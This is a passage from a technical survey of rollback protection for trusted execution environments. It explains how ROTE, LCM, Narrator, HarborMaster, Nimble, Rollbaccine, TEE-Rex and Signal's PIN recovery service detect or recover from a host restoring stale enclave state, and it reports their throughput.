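Niu and colleagues tested ROTE with five nodes on four desktop computers, with a simulated round trip of about 1 millisecond and an application state of 10 kilobytes. An update took 4.32 milliseconds, including the time to seal and store the state. ROTE handles updates one at a time, so it can complete at most 231 per second. In the same test, a TPM counter allowed 81 updates per second, and Narrator reached 5,880 by combining up to 60 updates into one exchange and overlapping successive exchanges. Niu and colleagues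 note that ROTE could combine updates in the same way, so much of this advantage is not specific to Narrator.

### LCM: evidence held by the clients

Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), which Brandenburger and colleagues also published in 2017, needs no other servers. Each client of the service stores two sequence numbers and a hash, however long the history grows. The enclave numbers every operation and extends a hash chain much like Memoir's:

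*h*ₜ = *H*(*h*ₜ₋₁ ∥ *o* ∥ *t* ∥ *i*),

where *o* is the operation, *t* its number and *i* the client that requested it. The enclave also keeps a table with the number and hash of each client's last operation.

A client sends each new operation with the number and hash from the last reply it received, and encrypts the message so that the host cannot read or change it. The enclave compares the number and hash with those in its table and halts if they differ. Otherwise it carries out the operation, updates the chain and the table, and gives the sealed state to the host. The reply contains the result, the new number and hash, and the client's old hash, which lets the client match the reply to its request.

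If the host restores a file from before a client's last operation, that client's next request will not match the table, and the enclave halts. Until then, the enclave may serve other clients from the old state. LCM therefore does not detect a rollback until an affected client sends another request.

A crash can also cause a mismatch without any attack, if the enclave saves an operation but stops before the client receives the reply. The client waits for a while and sends the request again, marked as a retry. If the enclave never saved the operation, the numbers match and it carries the operation out. If the enclave did save the operation, it uses the retry marker to recognize that the mismatch may come from a lost reply rather than an attack, and returns the result stored in its table.

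### A fork between two clients

Suppose Alice and Bob share an account that an LCM enclave manages. Alice deposits 300 dollars in operation 1, and Bob checks the balance in operation 2. The host then copies the sealed state. Alice pays out 100 dollars in operation 3, which leaves 200. The host starts a second instance of the enclave from the copied state and connects Bob to it. Bob pays out 250 dollars, although only 200 should remain, and his instance also numbers this operation 3.

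| Last operation in the table for | Alice's copy | Bob's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3, her payment | 1, her deposit |
| Bob | 2, his balance check | 3, his payment |

Neither client notices anything yet, because each sees a consistent history. But the host can never serve both from the same copy again without being detected. If it sends Bob's next request to Alice's copy, Bob's message refers to his payment, while the table still has his balance check, so the enclave halts. The same happens if it sends Alice's next request to Bob's copy. Numbers alone would not always reveal the mismatch, because the host can give one encrypted request to both copies and both may assign it the same number, but the hashes still differ if the earlier histories do.

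This property is called fork-linearizability. A history is linearizable if the operations appear to run one at a time, in an order consistent with when clients saw them start and finish. Under fork-linearizability, each client sees a linearizable history, and any two clients that have both seen an operation agree on all the operations before it. Alice and Bob agree about operations 1 and 2, and after the fork they can never both see a new one. According to Brandenburger and colleagues, this is the strongest consistency available against rollback when clients do not communicate directly and the enclave has no trusted permanent memory.

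LCM also tells clients which of their operations are stable, so that they can detect a fork that the host maintains carefully. An operation is stable with respect to another client once that client's history includes it too. Alice's payment would become stable with respect to Bob when he completed a later operation in the same history. Bob's next request confirms to the enclave that he received its previous reply. Every reply from the enclave includes the latest operation that a majority of clients (both, if there are only two) has seen.

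After the fork, Alice's new operations never become stable. She cannot tell from this alone whether the host has cut Bob off or Bob is inactive, so a client who never hears from the others can continue on a fork indefinitely without proof of an attack. The clients could agree to send a dummy operation every hour and treat a longer silence as a warning, or they could compare their latest hashes by telephone. Alice can also wait for an operation to become stable before she does anything that depends on it.

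In larger groups, a majority may not notice that the host has separated it from the other clients. If the host splits five clients into groups of three and two, operations from the group of three still become stable among a majority, but operations from the group of two do not. Operations that are stable among a majority still form a single consistent history, because any two majorities share a client and that client cannot be on both sides of the fork.

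LCM assumes that all clients are honest and trust one another, so it gives no protection in the PIN example, where the person guessing is the attacker. Whenever the host rolls the enclave back, a dishonest client can restore its own old number and hash to match. The owner of the PIN might detect the rollback at the next login, but by then the attacker may have found the PIN.

For services with honest clients, LCM reduces throughput modestly. Brandenburger and colleagues used it to protect a simple database on a desktop computer with up to 32 simulated clients. With requests grouped in batches, LCM achieved 72 to 98 percent of the throughput of the same database in SGX without rollback protection. Those tests did not wait for each write to reach the disk, although crash recovery requires that wait. When both systems waited and used the same batching, LCM achieved 71 to 75 percent. LCM is also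 easier to move to another server than a hardware counter. The old enclave attests a new one on that server and passes it the key to the stored state, and the clients notice no change.

### Does crash recovery require extra hardware?

Brandenburger and colleagues conclude that without extra hardware, no protocol can both survive crashes seamlessly and prevent rollback. This is right for a single machine, because a sealing key cannot show which file is the latest.

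The claim is too strong for a group of machines. Narrator prevents rollback using ordinary SGX servers without hardware counters, and it lets an application resume by itself after a crash. Its helpers keep the digest of the latest state and input in memory, so the record survives as long as most of them keep running. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) presents a recovery procedure for replicated storage that needs neither trusted counters nor persistent storage.

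Narrator needs other servers, but a data centre operator usually has them already, and they need no special components. A more serious limitation is that Narrator works only for deterministic programs, a restriction that Brandenburger and colleagues had explicitly rejected for LCM. Recovery can also fail. If a helper crashes several times without making progress, the others may hold conflicting digests with the same number, in which case the crashed helper stops instead of choosing one.

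The impossibility still holds if all the enclaves in a group lose their memory at once. Each enclave must then either trust a file from the host or refuse to run, as a single machine must.

### HarborMaster: rollback as a broken chain of cause and effect

LCM's check works because a client's request depends on an earlier operation that the restored enclave has not performed. *HarborMaster* (Mishra, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to clusters in which many TEEs process data together. These TEEs constantly exchange messages, so they hold evidence of one another's progress. According to Mishra and colleagues, earlier detection systems slowed the TEEs by making them coordinate during normal operation or write much larger logs.

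HarborMaster checks for violations of causality. One event causally precedes another if it happened earlier on the same worker, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Suppose the first worker applies update 8 and sends the result to the second, which uses it. The host then restores the first worker to its state after update 7. The second worker's history now depends on an update that is missing from the first worker's history, which cannot happen in an honest run.

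The workers log these dependencies while continuing their normal work. A separate auditing service checks the logs for contradictions, so the workers do not have to agree on a counter value before each step. Mishra and colleagues ran HarborMaster in confidential virtual machines on AMD SEV-SNP. Logging added 8 to 35 percent overhead, and the application scaled linearly, as it did without protection.

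Causal evidence exists only if something outside the restored worker depends on the lost events. If the first worker had applied update 8 without sending a message, and no record of it had reached the auditor, no evidence would contradict the worker's return to update 7. The PIN checker is an extreme case because it works alone, and no other worker records its guess count. The host could also restore all the workers to old states that agree with one another. Only the auditor or an outside client could then hold contradictory evidence, so the auditor's own records must be safe from rollback.

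An auditor needs time to find even a visible contradiction in the workers' logs. If the workers keep running during the audit, a restored worker may send a payment or release a secret before the auditor finds the contradiction. An application can prevent this by delaying such outputs until the audit has covered the events that led to them.

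## Nimble: A Shared Ledger for Confidential Cloud Services

A cloud customer could run ROTE or Narrator on rented servers, but would then have to maintain a group of machines just to track version numbers. It would be simpler for the cloud provider to run one such service for all its customers, but the provider is the party those customers want protection from. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu et al., 2023) describes a service that the provider runs entirely by itself and that still lets an application detect when the provider returns old state.

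Cloud providers constantly replace machines because of failures and maintenance, but Angel and colleagues point out that ROTE and Narrator have no procedure for changing which machines belong to the group. CCF, a Microsoft framework that runs a full replication protocol inside TEEs, has such a procedure, but its roughly 55,500 lines of trusted code are too many for most customers to audit.

Nimble separates safety from liveness and runs only the code that safety depends on in a TEE, which keeps the trusted code to about 2,300 lines. Safety means that an application never accepts a stale answer, and liveness means that its requests eventually get an answer. Putting the liveness code in a TEE would gain nothing, because a malicious provider can always switch the machines off.

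### Endorsers, coordinators and storage

Nimble gives each application a ledger, a list of blocks that can only grow. Each entry contains a new block and a hash of the entry before it:

*t*ₙ = (*H*(*t*ₙ₋₁), *b*ₙ),

where *b*ₙ is the *n*th block and *t*ₙ the *n*th entry. The latest entry is called the tail. It identifies the whole ledger, in the same way that Memoir's hash identifies the whole history of inputs.

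Ordinary cloud storage, such as Microsoft's Azure Table, holds all the blocks in each ledger. It survives crashes but does not protect against the provider. Endorsers provide that protection. They are small programs that run in TEEs and keep only the tail of each ledger and its position. An endorser can create a ledger, add a block or report the tail, but it has no function for returning a ledger to an earlier state. It generates a signing key when it starts, and attestation shows that the key belongs to genuine endorser code. If an endorser crashes, it permanently loses its key and memory.

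Untrusted programs called coordinators pass requests between the applications, the storage and the endorsers. An application accepts an answer only if it comes with a receipt, which is a set of signatures on that answer from a majority of the endorsers. As in ROTE, any two majorities overlap, so every valid read involves at least one endorser that signed the latest append.

The provider could also start a second group of endorsers with empty ledgers. To guard against this, each Nimble instance has a permanent identifier, which is a hash of its first endorsers' public keys. Every signature covers this identifier. Angel and colleagues assume the identifier is public knowledge, but in practice the application has to get it from somewhere the host cannot change, such as a configuration that attestation covers.

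### Appending a block

Suppose the PIN checker has saved version 7 of its state and is about to save version 8. Its ledger has the label ℓ, and there are three endorsers. The checker also has its own signing key.

1. The checker signs the label ℓ, the new state and the number 8, and puts the state and the signature in a block.
2. It sends the block to a coordinator and gives 8 as the expected position.
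3. The coordinator adds the block to the storage and then sends it to the endorsers.
4. Each endorser checks that its copy of the ledger is at position 7. It computes the new tail, moves to position 8, and signs the identifier, label, tail and position.
5. Once two endorsers have signed, the coordinator returns their signatures as the receipt.
6. The checker verifies the receipt and then tells the user whether the PIN was right.

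An endorser that missed an earlier block refuses block 8 and reports its position. The coordinator then sends it the missing block from storage. The expected position also limits cloning, because if two copies of the checker each try to append a different block 8, at most one can get a majority. The other has to read the latest state and try again.

An application with a large state can keep it in any storage service and append only a digest to the ledger. It saves the state before appending the digest, so a crash between the two steps does not lock it out. If it restarts and finds, for example, version 8 in storage but position 7 in the ledger, it completes the append.

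With a plain counter, this order of writing let the host collect thousands of files numbered 8 and load them in turn. Nimble's ledger records the digest of a single file, so only one of them can become current. The host can still choose which one, a weakness Parno and colleagues found in their tentative-result scheme. An application can avoid this by appending each guess to the ledger before checking it, as Memoir does.

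### Reading with a fresh challenge

After a restart, the checker finds the latest version as follows:

1. The checker generates a nonce, a random number of, for example, 128 bits, and sends it with the label ℓ.
2. The coordinator forwards the request to the endorsers. Each signs the identifier, label, tail, position and nonce.
3. The coordinator returns the latest block with signatures from a majority.
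4. The checker verifies that the keys belong to genuine endorsers of the right instance, that a majority signed the same answer, and that the answer contains the nonce and matches the block.
5. It verifies its own signature inside the block, which must cover the label ℓ and the position that the endorsers reported.

If any check fails, the checker stops. Otherwise it continues from that state.

A read may fail to get a majority while other copies of the application are appending, because the endorsers may be at different positions. After several failed attempts, the coordinator attaches the read to the next append, and each endorser performs both in one step.

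Nimble includes an endpoint so that developers do not have to write all these checks themselves. The endpoint is a 517-line program that runs in a confidential virtual machine and verifies receipts for applications. The application attests the endpoint and opens a secure channel to it. The endpoint is then part of the code that the customer trusts, and is included in the figure of 2,300 lines.

### Which replayed messages fail

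The provider sees every message and can store, repeat or redirect it. Each attempt fails a different check:

| What the provider tries | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Answer a read with an old receipt | The receipt contains an old nonce |
| Return an old block with a new receipt | The block does not match the tail that the endorsers signed |
| Send the same append twice | The endorsers are at position 8 and accept only position 9 |
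| Append an old block again at position 9 | The application's signature covers the old position |
| Return a block from another of the application's ledgers | The application's signature covers the other label |
| Append a block that the provider wrote | The block lacks the application's signature |
| Answer from a second instance of Nimble | The signatures cover a different identifier |

Endorsers do not check the application's signatures, so they would accept an old block at position 9, or one that the provider wrote. The application discovers the problem at its next read and stops. A malicious provider can therefore make a ledger unusable but cannot roll it back.

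### Replacing endorsers safely

Endorsers never restart, so every crash permanently removes one from the group. Without a way to replace them, Nimble would eventually lose its majority and stop for good. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which describes a system for private data processing, calls such a reconfiguration mechanism "critical for production systems" and notes that ROTE lacks one.

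A service like this is most vulnerable during reconfiguration. If the old group could still answer after the new one started, the provider could fork the ledger by sending some clients to each group. If the new group started from an old tail, every application that used the ledger would accept a rollback.

Suppose endorsers E1, E2 and E3 are to make way for F1, F2 and F3. The ledger is at position 8, but E3 missed the last append and is still at 7. The provider pretends that E1 has crashed and secretly keeps it running. The change takes three steps:

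1. Finalise. The coordinator sends the new group's public keys to E2 and E3. Each signs its complete state together with those keys, and then erases its own signing key.
2. Initialise. The coordinator gives F1, F2 and F3 a starting state. They sign a statement of what they received but do not yet answer clients.
3. Activate. The coordinator shows the new endorsers the signed statements from both groups, along with any blocks that an old endorser missed. The new endorsers start work only if this evidence passes their checks.

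Each new endorser checks that a majority of the old group has finalised in favour of exactly this new group, and that a majority of the new group has the same starting state. It then adds the missing blocks to each finalised endorser's state and checks that the result is the starting state. In this example, E3 lacks block 8, so the coordinator has to supply it. If the provider tried to start the new group at position 7, the check would fail on E2's state, because adding blocks to a ledger at position 8 cannot produce one at position 7. The provider could not avoid this by leaving out E2, because two of the three endorsers signed block 8, so any two it finalises include at least one of them.

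The old group can no longer answer, because only E1 still has a signing key and one signature is not a majority. The provider also cannot create two new groups, because each would need a majority of the old endorsers to finalise in its favour. Any two majorities share at least one endorser, and an endorser finalises in favour of only one group.

The provider might also list E1 as a member of the new group without finalising E1. But every signature covers the list of current members as well as the identifier, and E1 would still sign with the old list, so its signatures would not count. The new group would then have one fewer working member.

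The identifier stays the same throughout, so an application that was offline during several changes can still recognise the service. The application requests the current list of endorsers and verifies their attestation. It need not check each earlier change, because genuine endorser code takes over an identifier only after checking the evidence from the previous group.

Nimble cannot answer requests while endorsers are being replaced. In tests, replacing three endorsers took a median of 0.8 seconds with 100,000 ledgers and 7.1 seconds with a million. Angel and colleagues suggest dividing the ledgers among separate groups of endorsers, so that one failure interrupts only some customers. The coordinator does not start a replacement by itself. In Microsoft's public code for Nimble, an operator or a monitoring program has to run a separate command to add new endorsers.

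### What the formal proof covers

Angel and colleagues proved the safety of Nimble's core protocol with Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs automatically. They specified how an ideal ledger behaves and showed that the protocol always behaves that way. Their method came from IronFleet, an earlier project that covered only machines that crash, so they had to extend it to coordinators and storage that can return anything.

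The core protocol covers appends and reads by a fixed group of endorsers. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, note that the verification did not fully cover functions such as reconfiguration. Angel and colleagues sketch a proof for reconfiguration that relies on overlapping majorities. The sketch is convincing within its limits, but the Niu team's attack on ROTE also exploited a procedure for admitting restarted machines, so a machine-checked proof would be most valuable for reconfiguration.

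The proof also covers a model of the endorser rather than the code that runs, which is written in Rust for AMD SEV-SNP and in C++ for Intel SGX. Only the Rust version supports reconfiguration. Later systems that build on Nimble inherit these gaps. For example, *ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps digests of an AI agent's memory in a ledger based on Nimble and assumes that the ledger is safe.

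### Throughput and latency

Angel and colleagues tested Nimble on Microsoft's Azure cloud with three endorsers in different availability zones, so that the loss of one data centre would leave a majority. Requests went through a load balancer to several endpoints, and the times include the verification of receipts. With endorsers on AMD SEV-SNP, the results were:

| Storage | Operation | Peak throughput per second | Median latency |
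|---|---|---|---|
| In memory | Append or read | About 50,000 | Under 2.5 ms |
| Azure Table | Append | About 2,600 | 30 to 40 ms |
| Azure Table | Read | About 50,000 | Under 3 ms |

The figures for the in-memory store are a best case, because it kept a single copy of the data and would have lost everything in a crash. The figures for Azure Table, which replicated the data across regions, are more realistic. The storage service made appends slower, and a few took up to two seconds. Reads stayed fast because the endorsers keep a copy of the latest block, so reads do not wait for storage. Endorsers in SGX were slower than those on AMD because they had to switch constantly between the enclave and the host's networking software.

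A single application can have much lower throughput. Nimble processes different ledgers in parallel, but it has to append blocks to any one ledger in order. If each append takes 30 milliseconds and has to finish before the next starts, a ledger can grow by only about 33 blocks a second.

Angel and colleagues ran into this limit when they adapted the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), which stores data for large-scale analysis. The work took three person-months and 1,689 lines of Java. They configured HDFS to append to the ledger once every 100 operations. File operations that changed data were then up to two or three times slower, while most of the complete analysis jobs they tested took about as long as before.

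Batching leaves the most recent operations unprotected. If the host crashes HDFS between two appends, it can undo up to 99 operations without detection. At peak load, operations stay unprotected for only tens of milliseconds, which may be acceptable for data analysis, where a job can be rerun. Batching would be useless for the PIN checker, because all ten guesses would fit inside one unprotected batch.

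Chu and colleagues object that batching breaks HDFS's durability guarantee, because HDFS then reports writes as durable while the host can still undo them. They repeated the test on Azure with an append after every operation, and throughput fell to fewer than 100 operations per second. Rollbaccine, which they designed, was 208 times as fast on operations that write. Although the comparison favors their own system, one of Nimble's designers, Srinath Setty, reviewed their Nimble experiments, and the result fits the arithmetic for a single ledger. How much Nimble slows an application therefore depends mainly on how often the application has to record its state.

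### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Nimble's guarantee depends on the endorsers' hardware, and in a group of three, one endorser with broken isolation can defeat it. Suppose E3 is still at position 7 and the attacker controls E2. Both can sign position 7 for a new nonce, and the application accepts the old block. ROTE can tolerate broken machines if the group is large enough, but any two majorities in Nimble are guaranteed to share only one endorser, which may be the broken one. An attacker who could forge attestations would not need any real endorsers, because applications accept a new group based on its attestation. Angel and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model, although the provider has physical access to the machines. They argue that customers who use TEEs in the cloud have already accepted this risk.

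A majority of the endorsers must also survive until the next reconfiguration, or Nimble can never produce another valid receipt. Applications would still never accept stale state, but they could not continue. Angel and colleagues suggest that customers regularly save copies of their ledger tails somewhere they trust. After a disaster, the customer and the provider could agree on the most recent copy and start a new instance from it. This authorised rollback might lose some updates, but the provider could not do it without the customer's consent.

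The endorser code itself may also need an update, for instance to fix a security flaw. But a new endorser normally checks that the old group ran exactly the same code, which rules out any update. Angel and colleagues only sketch a solution, in which the provider publishes the code of every version and customers decide whether to accept each change. Customers also have to trust that nobody exploited the old version before the update, because there is no known way for them to prove it.

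Finally, the application has to check everything it reads, because Nimble supplies the latest digest but cannot force a program to compare its data with it. In the modified HDFS, one server keeps the checksums of all data blocks and protects them through the ledger. The servers that hold the data load each block into protected memory, verify its checksum there, and send that same copy to the client. If they verified the block on disk and then read it again to send it, the host could replace it with an old version between the two reads.

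A successful check also does not restore missing data. Chu and colleagues classify Nimble as rollback resistant, but an application that stores only digests in the ledger gets only rollback detection, as with Memoir.

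## Rollbaccine and TEE-Rex: Recovering the Latest State from Replicas

If the host deletes the newest state, a program that can only detect rollbacks can never run again, and a customer whose database runs this way faces a permanent outage.

TEEs on other machines can hold the copies needed for recovery. But those machines also crash and restart, and a careless recovery can restore old data even when nobody has tampered with a disk.

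### How Rollbaccine copies a disk

Nimble requires developers to identify the state that matters in each application and send it to the ledger. Rollbaccine, built by Chu and colleagues, copies the whole disk, so nobody has to know which data matters. It is a Linux device mapper, a kernel module between the file system and the disk that handles every block read or written. It therefore works with any file system and any program that stores its data on that disk. The database PostgreSQL, one of the programs tested, has 1.3 million lines of code, too many to adapt by hand.

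One machine, the primary, runs the application, and the others are backups. All of them run in TEEs. A group needs at least *f* + 1 machines to survive *f* failures, so the smallest useful group is a primary and one backup.

Waiting for the backup at every write would be slow, so Rollbaccine waits only when an ordinary disk would also have to guarantee that data survives a crash. A disk may lose recent writes in a power cut. A program that cannot accept this calls fsync, and the file system then marks a write with a persistence flag. After a crash, the disk must still hold every completed write with a flag and all the earlier writes that the flag covers, but any other write may or may not survive.

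Suppose that the PIN checker raises its guess count from 3 to 4:

1. Write. The file system sends the block with the new count, without a flag. Rollbaccine encrypts the block, keeps a hash of it in protected memory and gives it the next number, say 41. It queues the block for the backup and sends it to the local disk. The write is complete as soon as the local disk accepts it.
2. Flush. The checker calls fsync, and the file system issues write 42 with a flag. Rollbaccine reports this write as complete only after the backup confirms that it has received everything up to 42. The checker then compares the PINs.
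3. Crash. The host cuts the primary's power and restores its disk to the time when the count was 3.
4. Recovery. The restarted primary gets the hashes from the backup and checks its whole disk against them. The block with the count does not match, so it copies that block from the backup. The checker resumes with a count of 4.

If the power fails between the first two steps, the recovered count may be 3 or 4. Neither value helps the host, because the checker has not yet compared the PINs.

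Only the primary handles reads, and it checks each block against the hash in memory. If a block fails the check, Rollbaccine deliberately crashes the machine and starts the recovery. The hashes for the 600-gigabyte disk in the tests took 2.4 gigabytes of memory. Rollbaccine can arrange the hashes in a tree and keep the lower layers on disk, which reduced the memory used to as little as 9.6 megabytes but slowed reads and writes.

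The backup must preserve the order of writes to the same block, but it can process writes to different blocks in parallel. Its disk may therefore differ from the primary's at any moment. This is safe because the backup always holds a state that the primary's disk could have had after an ordinary crash.

Rollbaccine is stricter than a disk about one of the two kinds of flag. On a disk, that flag covers only the write that carries it, but Rollbaccine also makes the backup wait for all earlier writes. Otherwise, two backups could each hold a flagged write that the other lacked, and neither would have the latest state.

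### Replacing a crashed machine

The host might pretend that the primary has crashed and keep it running alongside its replacement, as it could with Nimble's endorsers. Rollbaccine therefore treats every restart as a change of membership. The customer, or a reliable third party, gives the restarted machine a new identity, and the machine joins a new group that excludes its old identity.

CCF, Microsoft's framework for replication in TEEs, stores the list of groups. The recovering machine registers its new group there, retrieves the earlier ones, and tells their members to stop serving them. It must receive a reply from at least one member of each earlier group. With one primary and one backup, this prevents the old primary from completing another flush, because the backup no longer confirms its writes. The old primary could apparently still answer read-only requests from its own disk if the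 host blocked the message, so clients also need a way to identify the current primary.

CCF takes no part in normal reads and writes, and one CCF service can support many Rollbaccine groups. But the customer has to trust CCF too, and Nimble's designers had rejected it because of the size of its code.

In a test with PostgreSQL, Chu and colleagues simulated an attack by overwriting the first 100 megabytes of the primary's disk. Copying the hashes took 11 seconds and checking the disk took about 395. Restarting the primary on Azure took another 655 seconds, so the database was unavailable for nearly 18 minutes. When they did the same to the backup, Azure moved it to a new machine in 60 seconds, and recovery took just under eight minutes in total.

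### The cost for PostgreSQL, HDFS and two file systems

Chu and colleagues ran the tests on Azure, on machines with AMD SEV-SNP and a network round trip of 0.3 milliseconds. Besides Nimble, they compared Rollbaccine with three kinds of storage that do not stop rollback. The first was a local disk with no protection. The second added Linux's standard modules for encryption and integrity, which keep their hashes on the same disk as the data. The third was the fastest replicated disk that Azure offers for confidential virtual machines. The table gives the loss of throughput relative to the unprotected disk:

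| Workload | Flushes | Rollbaccine | Azure's replicated disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL, simulated sales transactions | About 1 in 5 operations | 15% | 35% |
| HDFS, file operations | Not stated | At most 5% | 13% |
| Mail server on ext4 and xfs | Every 4 operations | 71% | More than Rollbaccine |
| Web server on ext4 and xfs | None | About the same | About the same |

The good results for PostgreSQL and HDFS partly reflect other bottlenecks. The PostgreSQL transactions competed for the same data, and the HDFS benchmark sent all its requests through a single thread. The mail server was limited by the disk, so its result better indicates how much performance a program that flushes constantly would lose. In separate low-level tests, flushed writes took up to 433 percent longer than on the unprotected disk. A more distant backup would be less likely to fail with the primary, but would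 slow every flush further.

The slowest version of Rollbaccine on PostgreSQL was a variant that waited for the backup at every write. This supports the central design choice of waiting only at flushes.

### What the proof covers and what Rollbaccine leaves open

Chu and colleagues prove that every history of reads, writes and crashes under Rollbaccine is one that an ordinary disk could have produced. Between crashes, the primary handles operations on the same block one at a time, so each read returns the latest write. Each backup holds a state that the crash rules allow, and recovery always starts from the disk of the last primary or one of its backups. By induction, the disk is in a permitted state after any number of crashes.

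This is a proof sketch on paper, and its recovery step relies on an existing proof for Matchmaker Paxos, a protocol for changing the members of a group. The sketch covers Rollbaccine's protocol but not its 3,938 lines of kernel code. Evidence for the code comes from 577 crash tests on ext4, all of which Rollbaccine passed.

The guarantee applies only to the disk. A program that doesn't flush its writes can still lose its guess count in a crash, and one that relies on the host's clock or on weak random numbers can still be attacked. If an application keeps its data in a cloud database, the provider would have to run that database on Rollbaccine too.

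Recovery also assumes that no more than *f* machines fail together, although one provider may control them all. If the provider attacks every machine, the application stops for good, as it would with detection alone. Chu and colleagues argue that customers could then take action against the provider, which is a commercial deterrent rather than a technical one. Even without an attack, a group of two cannot complete a flush while one machine is down, so somebody has to replace that machine promptly.

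### How a completed write disappears

Rollbaccine needs CCF to keep track of the current group. In *TEE Is Not a Healer*, Keshavarzi and colleagues study what replicas can do without outside help. They consider a register, the simplest kind of shared storage, which holds one value that clients can read or overwrite.

Suppose that replicas A, B and C each hold a copy in a TEE. A writer waits for confirmation from two of them, and a reader asks two and takes the newer value. Any two pairs overlap, so a reader should always find the last completed write. A replica that restarts asks the other two for their values and adopts the newer one. This looks reasonable, but it can lose data:

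| Event | A | B | C | Confirmations the writer has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C receives the new value first and confirms it | Old | Old | New | C |
| C crashes, restarts and copies from A and B | Old | Old | Old | C |
| B receives the new value and confirms it | Old | New | Old | B and C |

The writer now has its two confirmations and treats the write as complete. A client that reads from A and C gets the old value from both. A majority took part in the write, but C's confirmation was out of date by the time B's arrived. The host needed only a well-timed restart and some slow messages to cause this, without using a stale file.

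Keshavarzi and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in a 2023 protocol by Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues for replicating TEEs. ROTE prevents this flaw with a second round of messages, but the same helpers must answer both rounds. Keshavarzi and colleagues object that an update may never finish if helpers keep failing between rounds.

### How many replicas are enough

The simpler of their two models, the static one, sets fixed limits for the whole life of the system. At most *k* replicas are faulty, which means that they stop permanently, never stop crashing, or roll back. At most *r* of these roll back. Up to *b* others crash at least once but keep their latest state and eventually stay up. A register that is always correct and always finishes its operations is possible exactly when

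*n* ≥ 2*k* + min(*b*, *r*) + 1.

The minimum appears because the register can be built in two ways. In one, replicas reload their state from disk after a restart. Reads and writes each wait for *n* − *k* replicas, so any read shares at least *n* − 2*k* replicas with any earlier write. If that number is at least *r* + 1, at least one of the shared replicas has never rolled back. This gives *n* ≥ 2*k* + *r* + 1, which has the same form as ROTE's formula.

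In the second method, replicas store nothing on disk, and a replica that has restarted never answers a read again. Writes wait for *n* − *k* replicas and reads for *k* + 1, so the two groups always share a replica, and that replica has never crashed. But at least *k* + 1 replicas must stay up throughout, which requires *n* − *k* − *b* ≥ *k* + 1, or *n* ≥ 2*k* + *b* + 1. With *k* = 2, *r* = 2 and *b* = 1, the first method needs seven replicas and the second needs six.

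Fixed limits do not suit a service that runs for years, because sooner or later every machine restarts. The dynamic model therefore allows any number of replicas to roll back. At most *d* replicas may fail permanently or go on crashing for ever, and the rest must eventually stay up. Until then, one of two conditions must hold. Either any two crashes are more than *M*Δ apart, where Δ is the longest message delay, or at least *n* − *c* replicas never crash at all. The number of replicas must satisfy

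*n* ≥ *d* + *c* + 1,

where *c* is at least *d*, and greater than *d* if the system relies on the first condition.

Keshavarzi and colleagues designed an algorithm, TEE-Rex, that works with this minimum number of replicas when *M* is at least 12. With *d* = 1 and *c* = 2, four replicas are enough even if all of them restart in turn. If no message took longer than 10 milliseconds, the crashes would have to be more than 120 milliseconds apart.

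TEE-Rex relies on the limit on crash frequency only to make progress. If crashes exceed that limit, it may stop answering, but it never returns an outdated value. It also does not need to know Δ or measure time.

### How TEE-Rex recovers a replica

TEE-Rex gives each replica an incarnation number, which goes up at every restart. Each replica also keeps a crash vector, a list of the highest incarnation number it knows for every member of the group. Nothing is on disk. A restarted replica recovers in five steps:

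1. It marks itself as stale. While stale, it does not answer reads or accept new values.
2. It asks *d* + 1 replicas that are not stale for its last provisional incarnation number, adds one, and stores the result as provisional with *n* − *d* replicas.
3. It adopts the new number and stores it with *n* − *d* replicas again, this time as final.
4. It requests the full state from *d* + 1 replicas that are not stale and includes its new number. Each of them records the number in its crash vector before replying.
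5. It takes the newest value it received, combines the crash vectors, and removes the stale mark.

Every confirmation contains the replica's incarnation number and its crash vector, so writers can now recognise an outdated one. In the example, C first confirms the new value with incarnation number 1. It restarts with number 2, and B records this when it answers C's request. The crash vector in B's confirmation then shows the writer that C has reached number 2. The writer discards C's earlier confirmation and sends the value again, so the write is not complete until a second replica holds it.

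The provisional number replaces a hardware counter. If a replica stored only the final number and crashed halfway through, it might not find that number during its next recovery and could use it again, making an old confirmation look current. With two stages, the replica does not start using a number until enough others have stored it. If each replica had a trusted counter for this purpose, a gap of six message delays between crashes would be enough, instead of 12.

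Without crashes, reads and writes each take two round trips, as in comparable systems that ignore rollback. *TEE Is Not a Healer* gives pseudocode and proofs, so TEE-Rex's speed in a real data centre is an open question. As with Narrator, no replica can recover after a power cut that hits all of them, and TEE-Rex also loses the value itself because nothing is on disk.

### Signal's recovery service

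A register is not enough to enforce a guess limit. Two servers handling guesses at the same moment could both read a count of 3 and write 4, which would give the attacker an extra guess. The servers have to agree on the order of the guesses as well as store the count.

Signal's PIN recovery service does both. Signal's *Technology Preview for secure value recovery*, which announced the first version in December 2019, explains that the service involves a server because anyone who holds data encrypted under a short PIN can try every PIN offline. Making each attempt slower helps only a little, because the user's own phone has to do the same calculation. Connell and colleagues described the third version in July 2024, while Signal was still deploying it. The second version already used the same protocol for agreement between servers.

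Signal's enclaves can keep all their state in memory because it is small. With 100 million users, each server needed 18.5 gigabytes of memory, or 185 bytes per user. When a server crashes, a new one with a new identity replaces it, proves through attestation that it runs the same code, and copies the data from a member of the group. Because the old identity is not reused, a server that lost its record of a vote in the crash cannot vote again in the same election.

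The servers use a modified version of Raft, a protocol in which an elected leader adds requests to a log and the other servers copy it. They commit each guess to the log before they answer, so a crash cannot leave a guess uncounted. Production groups have seven servers, and five must agree on each entry. Any two sets of five share at least three servers, so the log stays correct even if an attacker with physical access rolls back the memory of two servers at once. Requiring five lowers availability, because the group can lose only two servers at a time instead of the three it could lose with an ordinary majority of four.

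The third version has three such groups, one each in Intel SGX on Azure, AMD SEV-SNP on Google Cloud and Nitro enclaves on Amazon's cloud. Each group holds a different key for every user. The phone sends a disguised form of the PIN to each group, which applies its key and returns the result without learning the PIN or whether it was right. The phone combines the three results to recover the secret. After a set number of requests, each group deletes its key for that user. An attacker has to break all three groups to get around the limit.

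An honest user also needs all three groups to recover a secret. If every server in one group stops, that group's keys disappear with its memory, and the secrets stored with the service are lost even though the other two groups still work. Signal accepts this, writing in the notes to its published code that it would "happily discard every secret in the system rather than expose one".

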